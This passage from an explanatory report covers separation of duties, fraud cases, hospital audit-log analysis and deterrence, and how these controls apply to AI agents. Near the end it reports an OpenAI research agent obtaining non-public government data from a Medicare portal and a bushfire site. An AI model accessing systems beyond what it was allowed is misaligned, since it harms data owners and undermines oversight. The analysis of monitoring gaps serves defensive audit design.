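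People can instead approve a type of task. A manager who understands insurance requests approves the token's terms once, along with the condition that the software may issue a token only if a doctor has already ordered the drug for that patient. After that, people see only the requests that don't fit and any proposed changes to the terms. An auditor needs every dated version of the terms and the name of whoever approved it, because a mistake in them would affect thousands of grants before anyone read a complaint.

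This works for repetitive jobs but not for an instruction such as "find out why the chart system is slow", because nobody knows beforehand what the agent will have to look at. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list as an open question how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. A partial answer is to grant access in stages. The agent starts with permission to read performance data, which contain no patient information, and has to make a new request before changing anything.

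A person should still approve each grant that would let an agent change permissions, alter logs or read the chart database directly. If an agent needs so many of these grants that nobody can review them properly, it probably has the wrong tool. For example, an agent that restarts a stalled program thirty times a day needs a tool that can only restart that program, not an administrator's login to the server.

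## Separation of duties and whether agents can satisfy it

A bank can limit how much a payments clerk may send and to whom, but the clerk can still pay a fake invoice within those limits. Separation of duties makes this harder, because a fraud then needs two people and an honest mistake has to get past both.

### A payment in two steps

Suppose a bank owes £80,000 to the firm that repairs its cash machines. The payment usually goes like this:

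1. A clerk enters the supplier, the account number and the amount, and the system saves the payment as pending.
2. A supervisor compares the pending payment with the invoice, the order and the supplier's details on file.
3. The supervisor releases or rejects it.
4. Before sending the money, the system checks that two different accounts entered and released the payment.

*Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) gives creating a payment and approving it as the classical example of the rule. Software can guarantee step 4 but not step 2. A supervisor who releases the payment without opening the invoice leaves the same log entry as one who reads every line.

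In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties one of the two main parts of a security model for businesses. The other is that staff can change the ledger only through approved programs, such as one that always takes from one account exactly what it adds to another. The system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a program and the data that the user may change with it. A clerk's triple might be (clerk, enter payment, pending payments) and a supervisor's (supervisor, release payment, ledger). Someone has to certify that the list keeps incompatible duties separate, and whoever certifies a program may not run it.

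The approved programs keep the bank's records consistent with one another. They can't show that the records match the outside world, because a computer normally can't see whether anyone repaired the cash machines. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) quotes Clark and Wilson's answer, which was to divide the work into parts and have a different person do each.

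### How many people does it take?

Clark and Wilson's example has four steps: ordering goods, matching the invoice to the order, confirming the goods arrived, and authorizing payment. Using a different person for each step may be excessive. Li and colleagues suggest that the whole task should require at least three people, and that nobody should be able to both order goods and authorize payment.

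Their general rule covers a task that needs n permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and that should take at least k people. The rule holds if no group of k − 1 users has all n permissions between them. For every choice of k − 1 users,

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

They test it on a small company where each employee has the permissions of one or two departments:

| Employee | Order goods | Match invoice | Confirm arrival | Authorize payment |
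|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | | | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | Yes | | |
| Carl | Yes | | | |

No one at the company can both order and pay. But Alice and Bob have all four permissions between them, so two people can complete a purchase, which breaks the company's rule that it should take three.

With three employees, an auditor can see at a glance whether permissions satisfy a separation-of-duties rule. In a bank with 5,000 accounts, a two-person rule means checking whether each account has enough permissions to complete the task alone. A three-person rule means checking about 12.5 million pairs, and a four-person rule about 21 billion groups of three. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. However, the difficulty comes from the number of people the rule requires, and few banks need more than three.

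As a shortcut, most systems ban anyone from holding two particular roles, such as "enters payments" and "releases payments". Software can check such bans quickly. Checking whether a set of bans enforces the k-person rule is also coNP-complete, even for pairs of roles and a two-person rule, although standard logic-solving software can often handle problems of this type. The bans' effectiveness also depends on which permissions each role includes. If an administrator adds the release permission to the entry role, one clerk can complete a payment alone without violating any ban.

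These are *static* rules, because they restrict which permissions people have. A *dynamic* rule restricts what people do with a particular transaction. Two colleagues can both have permission to enter and release payments, but neither can release a payment they entered themselves. This suits small teams. Nash and Poland described a widely used commercial product for financial transactions that worked this way.

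A static rule can fail even if every daily check passes. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who orders goods, loses the ordering permission and then gains permission to authorize payments. Bob can now pay for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. A dynamic rule would stop him because the system records who placed the order. Some products use "dynamic" for a weaker rule, which only stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Bob could get around that by logging out and back in.

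### One man on both sides at Barings

Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for trades. A back office is supposed to notice when a trader's reports don't match the trades, so Leeson was in effect checking himself. He hid his losses in secret accounts.

Kenneth Clarke, Britain's finance minister, presented the official inquiry's findings on Barings to Parliament in July 1995. According to Hansard (1995), the bank's hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and reached £827 million when it collapsed in February 1995. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the total at £927 million, including the cost of closing the remaining positions. Barings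 had capital of about £350 million, so it might have survived if someone had found the losses two months earlier.

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors had warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson and recommended that he give up the back office, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Barings didn't act on the advice. The Independent reported that, in the same audit, the auditors noted a shortage of experienced senior staff in the back office and worried about the profits Barings would lose if Leeson left for a competitor. Separation of duties requires a second person who understands the work well enough to object, and small offices often lack one.

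Head office in London could also have stopped Leeson, because he needed its money to cover his losses. Although one party requested each transfer and another paid it, London did not independently check the requests or reconcile them with any trading position. Its managers seem to have believed that they were lending to clients, which would have meant that Barings had lent more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, but nobody asked why.

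### Seventy-four alerts at Société Générale

The French bank Société Générale had the separate back office that Barings lacked, but it still lost €4.9 billion on Jérôme Kerviel's trades in January 2008. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, describes how Kerviel made huge bets on share prices and hid them behind false trades that appeared to cancel out the risk. The inspectors found 947 such trades. Kerviel often gave them a start date well in the future, because nobody would try to confirm them with the other party until a few days before that date. By then he had canceled them and entered new ones.

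The control staff did notice anomalies in Kerviel's trades. The inspectors counted 74 alerts, 39 directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly. In a typical case, an employee saw a trade with no proper counterparty and asked Kerviel about it. He explained, canceled or changed the trade, and the anomaly disappeared. The staff had mostly followed their procedures, which didn't require them to verify what a trader said or to report large anomalies to a manager. Kerviel also varied the false trades so that different people handled the queries, and he backed up his answers with forged emails seven times.

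Even the separation between departments was weaker than it looked. Almost 15% of the false trades were entered by a trading assistant who belonged to the operations division, not the trading desk, and was supposed to provide a first check on Kerviel. When the middle office asked about one discrepancy, the assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his explanation unchanged, so it seemed to come from an independent department. The inspectors suspected collusion but left the question to the courts, which convicted only Kerviel.

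A bank investigating itself has reasons to emphasize how clever the fraudster was. In 2016 a French appeal court cut the damages Kerviel owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss. The inspectors also linked the alerts to the fraud with hindsight. But their account of the alerts is credible because it embarrasses the bank.

An AI reviewer could easily repeat the control staff's mistake. If it asks the paying agent why an account number has changed, it will probably get a fluent answer. It should take the number from the supplier's file instead.

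### A wrong formula in Washington State's prisons

Prisons in Washington State released people too early for 13 years because of a wrong formula, though nobody was hiding anything. Prisoners can earn time off for good behavior, up to a third of the basic sentence for most offenses. Some also serve an "enhancement", extra time for something such as using a gun, which they can't shorten. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the prison department was wrongly denying these prisoners the credit they had earned in a local jail before sentencing. The department introduced the wrong formula when it reprogrammed its computer to include the credit.

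The Washington Governor's Office's *Department of Corrections* (2016), an investigation by two former federal prosecutors, gives an example. A prisoner has a basic sentence of 1,490 days, has spent 138 days in jail and has earned 69 days of credit there. Rounded to whole days, the two calculations are:

| | Correct | As programmed |
|---|---|---|
| Days that can still earn credit | 1,490 − 138 − 69 = 1,283 | 1,490 − 69 = 1,421 |
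| A third of those days | 428 | 474 |
| Credit already earned in jail | 69 | 69 |
| Total time off | 497 | 543 |

A third of 1,490 is 497, so the program gave this prisoner 46 days more than the law allowed.

Nobody at the department realized this for ten years. In December 2012 the father of a stabbing victim called to ask why his child's attacker was getting out so soon. An official in the victim services program redid the calculation and found that the release date was too early. The records manager reported the error to colleagues and asked for a software fix, which staff estimated would take about 36 hours of work. The IT group postponed the fix 16 times, and it went live in January 2016.

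A lawyer in the state Attorney General's office had advised the department to recalculate that one prisoner's date by hand and wait for the fix to correct everyone else's. Her supervisor received a copy of the advice but didn't remember seeing it. The Attorney General later concluded that the advice contributed to the delay, according to HeraldNet's *Internal review sheds light on role of AG in early release of prisoners* (2016).

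The usual figure of about 3,200 early releases, which the Washington State Senate (2016) used when it set up its own inquiry, is uncertain. The department counted up to 2,176 before December 2011 and 1,137 after. It thought as many as a quarter of the first group might not have left early, for example because they had lost credit for misbehaving, so the total could be as low as about 2,760. Jenkins, in *'Incompetence' And 'Inexplicable Failure' Led To Early Release Of Inmates*, reports that the early releases led to two deaths.

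A second clerk wouldn't have helped before 2012 because, as the investigators point out, the formula was wrong, and a calculation by hand would have given the same date as the computer. The victim's father found the error because he had his own expectation of how long the attacker would serve. A simple automatic check would also have found it. If a programmer who had never seen the formula had set the computer to reject any total above a third of the basic sentence, it would have rejected the total of 543.

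About four years after the scandal, another software fault led the department to release at least a dozen people too early or too late and to review as many as 3,500 cases, according to O'Sullivan and Brunner in *Corrections agency discovers sentence calculation problem*.

### Mistaken releases in England and Wales

Prisons in England and Wales released 262 people by mistake in the year to March 2025, up from 115 the year before. In October 2025 Chelmsford prison freed a man it should have transferred to an immigration removal center, and police took two days to find him. Ministers ordered extra checks before each release. In November the prisons minister, James Timpson, told the House of Lords that Wandsworth prison, which had also freed people by mistake, could go ahead and use AI. The proposed uses included reading documents, matching prisoners' aliases and calculating sentences.

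By October 2026, AI was also helping with the deliberate early release of prisoners, according to The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026). The opposition objected to the releases themselves.

An AI tool adds a second party to a release decision only if a clerk works out the date separately and someone has to settle any disagreement. If the clerk just signs off on the tool's date, the prison still has only one calculation. Matching aliases is a more promising use, since it brings in records that the clerk may not have looked at. It can't help if a court sent the prison the wrong paperwork and the tool reads the same documents.

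### Are two agents two parties?

Suppose a bank has one AI agent enter payments and another release them. Each has its own service account, so the payment system records two users and the k-person rule is satisfied for k = 2. But the rule counts accounts on the assumption that each belongs to a different person. A bank can create a thousand agents in an afternoon, and they may all run on the same model, follow instructions from the same administrator and read the same documents.

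The first requirement is that nobody can control both agents. An administrator who can rewrite both agents' instructions can make a payment alone, and so can an agent that can create or instruct its own reviewer. The bank should therefore apply the rule to whoever controls each agent as well as to the agents' accounts, and keep the approval log where neither the agents nor those who control them can change it.

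The second requirement is that the agents don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent misses a bad payment with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. (A correlation of 0 means that one agent's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same payments.) If the misses were independent, both would happen with probability p². Correlation adds the covariance of the two misses, which is r·p(1 − p), so

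P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the chance that the second agent misses a payment that the first has already missed, which is p + r(1 − p). With p = 0.05:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Bad payments released out of 10,000 | Chance the second agent misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 168 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 310 | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 100% |

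At r = 0.6, more than twelve times as many bad payments get through as with independent agents. Two Washington clerks using the same wrong formula would have been in the bottom row, where the second check catches no errors that the first missed.

These figures describe accidental errors. A fraudster who finds one fake invoice that fools both agents can resend it with a different amount, so the loss may be much larger than the table suggests.

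### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models picked the same answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of results, from 71 models, the average was about 60%. In another, from 349 models, every pair agreed more often than the 12.7% expected if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

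The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r in the table above depends on how often both are wrong together. Two models could rarely fail on the same question and still give the same wrong answer every time they did. A payment reviewer can miss a bad payment only by approving it, so two reviewers who both miss it agree 100% of the time, whether r is 0 or 1.

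*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a bank needs. It takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For the two payment agents, with p = 0.05, that share would be about 3% if r is 0 and 45% if r is 0.6. The paper also adjusts for how tempting each wrong answer is, since two models may give the same wrong answer to a trick question without having much else in common.

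*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and reports that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. One objection is enough to stop a payment, so for payment controls it matters more how often every model fails than how the majority votes. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 failed on the other 1.6%. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed on only 0.003% of questions, even if each model were wrong half the time.

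An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 of its models got wrong. Some of those questions may have had a wrong answer in the key. The models are also old, but better ones may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their errors.

For example, suppose a new generation of models cuts the miss rate of each of a bank's two agents from 5% to 2%, while r rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The share of bad payments that both agents miss would fall from 3.1% to 1.6%. The bank would be safer because the first agent is better. The second agent would catch about 20% of what the first one misses, down from 38%.

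None of these studies tested payments, so a bank has to measure r for itself. It can plant 1,000 fake bad payments that the system will never send. If each agent misses 50, including 31 that both miss, then r = (0.031 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0475 = 0.6. The bank should include the kinds of fraud it fears most in the test, and repeat it whenever either model changes.

### A different model, a fixed rule or a person

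The easiest improvement is to use a different model for the second agent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer, with the same underlying design or of similar size, agreed more on their errors. A bank should therefore choose a reviewer from another developer, but shouldn't assume that this makes the errors independent. Giving the second agent different evidence also helps. If both agents read the same forged invoice, both may accept it even if they use different models. If the second agent starts from the order and delivery records instead, it may find that nobody ordered the work.

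A fixed rule is a better second party for any check that people can state exactly. The payment system can refuse to pay if the account number differs from the one on file, if the bank has already paid that invoice, or if the amount exceeds the order. A persuasive document has no effect on such a rule. Rules also fail for different reasons from language models, usually because nobody anticipated the case, so a rule's misses should correlate only weakly with the agent's. But a rule can't judge whether an unusual repair was necessary. It can also be wrong for years, as Washington's formula was, so someone other than the author of the main calculation should write it and test it on cases worked out by hand.

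A human approver can find out things that aren't in the records, for example by phoning the supplier on a number the bank already had. A person can also lose their job for approving a fraud. But people check less carefully when a machine has given them an answer. In an experiment Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

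Approving payments is easier than reading mammograms, so the drop might be smaller in a bank. But the radiologists saw wrong suggestions often, and a supervisor who sees one bad payment in a thousand has less reason to stay alert. Seeing the agent's answer first raises r in the formula, because the person tends to miss what the agent missed.

The bank can reduce this effect by hiding the agent's entry until the supervisor has read the invoice and typed in the account number and amount. The system then compares the two entries. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it makes sense only for some payments. If the bank makes 1,000 payments a day and 20 of them go to new or changed accounts, a person can check those 20 this way while fixed rules and a second agent handle the other 980. The bank can plant bad payments to test whether the person is still paying attention.

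The bank also has to make sure the human approver personally approves each payment. A supervisor with 20 invoices to read may ask an AI assistant to go through the queue, and if the assistant works under the supervisor's login, the log will show a human release for each payment. The bank would then have two agents again, possibly running on the same model, without knowing it. To prevent this, it can require the supervisor to confirm each release on a separate device that no agent can operate, and use the retyping step to make sure they have opened the invoice.

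## Finding misuse among millions of log entries

A complete and accurate log is useful only if someone can find the misuse recorded in it. Fabbri and LeFevre report that the CareWeb chart system at the University of Michigan Health System logged over 4 million accesses in one week, by about 12,000 employees to the charts of 124,000 patients. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each access, checking that week's log would take 133,000 hours, or more than 3,300 people working full time for a week.

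Hospitals tended to check the log by hand after a complaint, or to watch the charts of famous patients like Britney Spears, whose records hospital employees improperly opened in 2008. Neither approach does much to protect an ordinary patient from a neighbor who works at the hospital and opens her records, because she can't complain about an access she doesn't know about.

### Explaining an access from other records

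Fabbri and LeFevre observed that a legitimate access usually leaves traces elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her chart, and it is better evidence than a reason he types in. They define an explanation as a path that starts at the patient in a log entry, runs through other tables in the database, and ends at the user in the same entry. "Alice had an appointment with somebody" doesn't explain Dr. Dave's access, because the path never reaches him.

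An explanation template is a general rule of this kind. The simplest is that the patient had an appointment with the person who opened the chart. As a database query, it looks like this:

```
SELECT Log.entry_id
FROM Log, Appointments
WHERE Appointments.patient = Log.patient
  AND Appointments.doctor = Log.user
```

The first condition links the patient in the log to an appointment, and the second links that appointment to the user. The query returns every entry that meets both conditions. It doesn't check dates, so an appointment in January would also count as a reason for Dr. Dave to have opened the chart in December. An administrator can add a date condition by hand.

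Few administrators know every reason why staff open charts, so the researchers wrote a program to find templates in the data:

1. It starts at the patient column of the log and lists the tables that link to it, such as appointments or medication orders.
2. For each path, it counts the log entries that have a match.
3. It drops any path that matches fewer than 1% of the entries. Adding another link can only reduce the number of matches, so no longer version of that path could reach 1% either.
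4. It extends the remaining paths by one link and counts again.
5. When a path reaches the user column of the log, it saves the path as a template.

Six days of data produced 277 templates, few enough for an administrator to read. Somebody needs to read them because the program selects patterns by how common they are and doesn't check whether they are proper. If enough employees looked up colleagues from their own department, that pattern could become a template too.

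Appointments usually name only the doctor, so they often couldn't explain why a nurse had opened a chart. The researchers therefore had a program group staff by which patients' charts they opened. Two employees counted as more closely connected if they had both opened a chart that few other people had. The program found 33 main groups. One clearly consisted of cancer center staff, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students on rotation there that week. A nurse's access then counted as explained if someone in the nurse's group had an appointment with the patient.

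### What the 94% includes

With these groups, the researchers could explain over 94% of accesses on the day they used for testing. Most of that comes from one very broad template, which counts an access as explained if the same employee has opened the same chart before. Such repeat accesses make up most of the log. When the researchers counted only the first time an employee opened a patient's chart, appointments, visits and documents involving that employee explained 11% of accesses. The mined templates, which also used the groups and records of lab tests, medication and X-rays, raised this to 73%.

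A template can reach a high figure by accepting almost anything, so the researchers also tested for false explanations. They created a fake log of the same size by pairing random employees with random patients, mixed it with the real one, and measured

precision = real accesses explained ÷ (real accesses explained + fake accesses explained)

The group templates had a precision of about 93% when they used only appointments, visits and documents. Adding lab, medication and X-ray records lowered it to 66%, so the templates accepted one fake access for every two real ones.

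Random fakes are also easier to catch than real misuse. With 12,000 employees and 124,000 patients, there are about 1.5 billion possible employee-patient pairs, and only about 500,000 of them occurred in the week's log, so a random pair nearly always looks odd. But people who snoop look up colleagues, neighbors and former partners, and sometimes a patient down the corridor whose doctor belongs to their own group. The templates would classify that last kind of access as legitimate every time.

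The "viewed before" template is worse, because it passes repeat views of a chart even when the first view was improper. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) tracked 225 hospital employees who had improperly opened a chart and received no warning. These employees committed 326 further violations, 313 of which involved the same patient as the first and so would have passed the template.

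One fix is to give each repeat access the same explanation as the first, or leave it unexplained if the first was. The auditor can then review pairs of employee and patient instead of single accesses, which reduces the week's 4 million accesses to 500,000 pairs. If the mined templates explained 73% of those pairs, 135,000 would remain unexplained.

### Why most alarms are false

Even on the generous count, the 6% of accesses without an explanation come to 240,000 a week. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 8,000 hours a week, the work of 200 full-time staff.

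Nearly all of that work would go into reviewing legitimate accesses. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included the nurses who help with IV lines across the hospital, the anesthesiologists, and the medical records office. These staff routinely open the charts of patients who have no appointment with them. Fabbri and LeFevre had only part of the hospital's data, and they expect that fuller records would explain more of the accesses.

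Nobody knows how common misuse is, but suppose it is one access in 10,000, or 400 a week. If the templates wrongly classify a quarter of these as legitimate, 300 remain among the 240,000 unexplained accesses, or one in 800. A reviewer who checks 30 accesses an hour would find a case of misuse about every 27 hours.

This is the base-rate problem, and it affects any method of searching for something rare. Let b be the share of accesses that are misuse, t the share of misuse that the method flags, and f the share of legitimate accesses that it also flags. Then

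P(misuse | flagged) = b·t ÷ (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

With b = 0.0001 and t = 0.75, a week of 4 million accesses gives:

| Legitimate accesses flagged (f) | False alarms a week | Misuse flagged | Chance that an alarm is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 240,000 | 300 | 1 in 800 |
| 1% | 40,000 | 300 | 1 in 134 |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 300 | 1 in 14 |
| 0.01% | 400 | 300 | 3 in 7 |

Catching more of the misuse hardly raises the chance that an alarm is real. Even if the method in the top row caught all 400 cases, only 1 in 600 alarms would be misuse. A hospital gains much more from recording the IV nurses' assignments, because that removes thousands of false alarms.

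### Looking for unusual behavior

Anomaly detection looks for people or accesses that differ from the usual pattern, rather than for a reason behind each access. A program might describe each employee by a few numbers, such as charts opened per shift, the share opened at night, and how many departments the patients came from. It then finds the employees with the most similar numbers and measures how much they differ. A ward clerk whose numbers are very different from every other ward clerk's goes to the top of the reviewer's list.

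Yeng and colleagues found 18 studies that applied such methods to the activity of health care staff. The most common methods were nearest-neighbor comparison (as in the example), decision trees, and Bayesian networks, which work with probabilities. They then tested several methods on simulated logs, and the best had a precision of 99.8%.

That figure is a poor guide to performance in a real hospital, because precision depends on the share of log entries that are misuse. Suppose a detector catches all misuse and has a precision of 99.8% on a log where half the entries are misuse. It wrongly flags about 0.2% of legitimate accesses. On a log where one access in 10,000 is misuse, the same detector's precision would be under 5%.

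Fabbri and LeFevre raise two other objections. The detector studied by Chen and colleagues compares each employee with others who open similar charts, so it can find an employee who behaves strangely overall but is likely to miss one who behaves well all year and then looks up one celebrity. It also doesn't show why an employee is suspicious. Reviewers know what to ask when they read "no appointment, no referral, no shared department", but not when they see only a score of 0.93.

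The monitoring also misses misuse that started before it did. If a login has opened 200 charts a day since the first day of the data, 200 charts a day counts as normal for that login.

### Choosing what to inspect

No hospital can investigate everything its methods flag, so it has to choose what to inspect. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) treats this choice as a game between a hospital and an employee who might misuse records. The hospital can inspect only one of n possible targets, such as charts. It picks the probability pᵢ of inspecting each target and a level of punishment x. The employee learns these numbers and then chooses the target with the best expected payoff.

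Write Hc(j) for the hospital's payoff if the employee misuses target j and an inspection catches it, and Hm(j) if the inspection misses it. Ec and Em are the employee's payoffs in the same two cases, before any punishment. If j is the target the employee will choose, the hospital's problem is to

maximize pⱼ·Hc(j) + (1 − pⱼ)·Hm(j) − a·x

subject to, for every other target i,

pᵢ·(Ec(i) − x) + (1 − pᵢ)·Em(i) ≤ pⱼ·(Ec(j) − x) + (1 − pⱼ)·Em(j)

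The probabilities must add up to 1, and x lies between 0 and 1. The inequality ensures that j is the employee's best choice. The hospital solves the problem once for each possible j and takes the best result. The term a·x accounts for the harm that harsh punishment does to the hospital, for instance when frightened staff become less productive. Multiplying p by x makes the problem difficult to solve exactly, and the paper's main contribution is a fast algorithm that gets as close to the best answer as the hospital wants.

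To illustrate the model's recommendation, suppose there are two charts, a celebrity's and a neighbor's. A curious employee gains 3 from looking at the celebrity's chart and 1 from looking at the neighbor's. An employee who is caught gains nothing and loses 1.

| Chance of inspecting the celebrity's chart | Expected gain from the celebrity's chart | Expected gain from the neighbor's chart |
|---|---|---|
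| 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the hospital inspects only the celebrity's chart, the employee can open the neighbor's instead, for an expected gain of 1. The employee could expect the same gain if the hospital tossed a coin to decide which chart to inspect. The hospital's best plan is to inspect the celebrity's chart two times out of three, which lowers the employee's expected gain to 1/3 whichever chart they open.

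Real employees don't calculate like this, and no hospital knows what each chart is worth to each employee. But the lesson about VIP monitoring doesn't depend on exact numbers. Hospitals should check access to famous patients' records more often, while still checking some access to everyone else's. The plan works even if staff know about it, so the hospital can publish it.

Later work has made the model more realistic. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several inspectors who can't all check the same things, for instance because one lacks the expertise or authority. In *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), the hospital can also show a warning when somebody requests a record, before any audit. If the person then withdraws the request, the auditor doesn't need to inspect it.

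The relation between inspection and punishment is easiest to see in a related model. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who may lie to obtain a payment, such as a welfare benefit. In the simplest case, a person entitled to nothing gains from a false claim only if

payment > chance of an audit × penalty

China reportedly fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. With a fine of ten times turnover, auditing one case in ten is enough to remove the expected gain, but with no penalty, even auditing every case would not remove it.

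### Do warnings stop people?

The best evidence on deterrence in hospitals comes from the trial that produced the 313 repeat visits. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large American academic medical center flagged 444 employees who had opened a chart without permission and weren't treating the patient. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225. The email said they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorized access violates privacy.

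| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Did it again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

This is a very large effect for an email. The hospital disciplined no one until the trial was over, so the warned employees were reacting to learning that somebody had noticed, and to whatever consequences they expected. The employees who weren't warned had good reason to think that nobody checked.

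Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized but also describe choosing the warned employees at random. One of the three researchers works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The trial covered one hospital and counted only the violations its system flagged, so it would have missed a warned employee who asked a colleague to look instead. None of this seems likely to explain a gap between 2% and 40%. But every employee in the trial had already been caught once, so the result doesn't show how many people never snoop because they know about the monitoring.

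Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, surveyed a broader group of 303 employees at a Taiwanese hospital. Those who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more likely to say they intended to follow the privacy rules. This is weak evidence, since employees who fill in a questionnaire at work have little reason to admit that they plan to break the rules.

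A warning also needs somebody to read the log and somebody to receive the email. Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, had neither. From April 2011 to April 2012, someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records every day, and nobody noticed. The records belonged to about 80,000 people, an average of about 220 a day. In 2017, Memorial paid $5.5 million to settle an investigation by the federal health department. According to the department, Memorial had failed to review its logs regularly even though it had identified the problem in several risk analyses since 2007.

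A program that compares the log with a list of people who have left is enough to find the misuse at Memorial, without templates or anomaly detection. It produces almost no false alarms, because every login by someone who has left is improper. Getting the list is difficult, because a hospital may not find out when a receptionist leaves a doctor's office across town. Checks like this should run every day, before anyone spends time on the 240,000 doubtful cases.

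### Eighty-three days at Services Australia

The OpenAI agent mentioned earlier, which was researching health spending in Australia, obtained non-public data in June 2026 from the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

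| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves the data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, where it waited about a day and a half for the next daily check. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Detection accounted for at most the first 54 days. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency, and better log analysis would not have shortened that.

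The agency appears to have learned of the access from OpenAI, which found it by reviewing old records. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. In a statement headed *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for what its models had done and for how it had responded.

A search on this scale is slow and expensive. OpenAI's wider review covers roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). It costs more than $500,000 a day, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). It was still finding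 old cases on 29 September, when it discovered that its agents had also obtained non-public bushfire data from a New South Wales government site in June.

Misuse may be as rare among AI agent runs as it is among log entries in a hospital. If 100 organizations had each been affected by a thousand runs, that would be 100,000 out of a billion runs, or one in 10,000.

Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records to identify agents probing other sites in May and June, and linked them to OpenAI. Martin also reports that security researchers dispute whether the Medicare access was a hack. OpenAI had told the agency that it found no evidence of access to personal information or patient-level records. By 25 September neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity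 logs, so outsiders could not verify that statement or settle whether the access was a hack.

### What changes when the log belongs to an agent

An AI agent's accesses should be easier to explain than a nurse's. A nurse's job covers whatever happens on the ward that night, while the hospital's AI agent for insurance handles one form for one patient and one drug. The agent also has no corridor conversations that would justify opening another chart. A template for explaining its accesses could require an earlier doctor's order for that patient and type of document.

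This works only if the order is specific, since an order to "prepare whatever the insurer needs" would cover almost any document. The "viewed before" template should never apply to agents, because having read a chart for an earlier task doesn't justify reading it again for a new one.

Agents will also produce many more log entries. If 200 agents each do 40 tasks a day and open 20 documents per task, they will log 160,000 accesses a day, or 1.1 million a week. That is more than a quarter of what 12,000 Michigan employees produced. If the template covered all but 0.1% of the agents' accesses, about 1,100 would remain each week, a full-time job for one reviewer. If it covered 94%, as in Michigan, about 67,000 would remain.

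Comparing agents with one another is less useful than comparing staff with one another. When 200 agents run on the same model with the same instructions, they may all start reading psychiatric notes on the same day, and none will stand out. The hospital can instead compare each agent with its own past, but a model update may change an agent's behavior overnight for harmless reasons. Reviewers should expect a burst of alarms after every update and should check them, because new faults also appear then.

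Random checks, on the other hand, suit agents better than people. If a share q of tasks contains an improper access, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n tasks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

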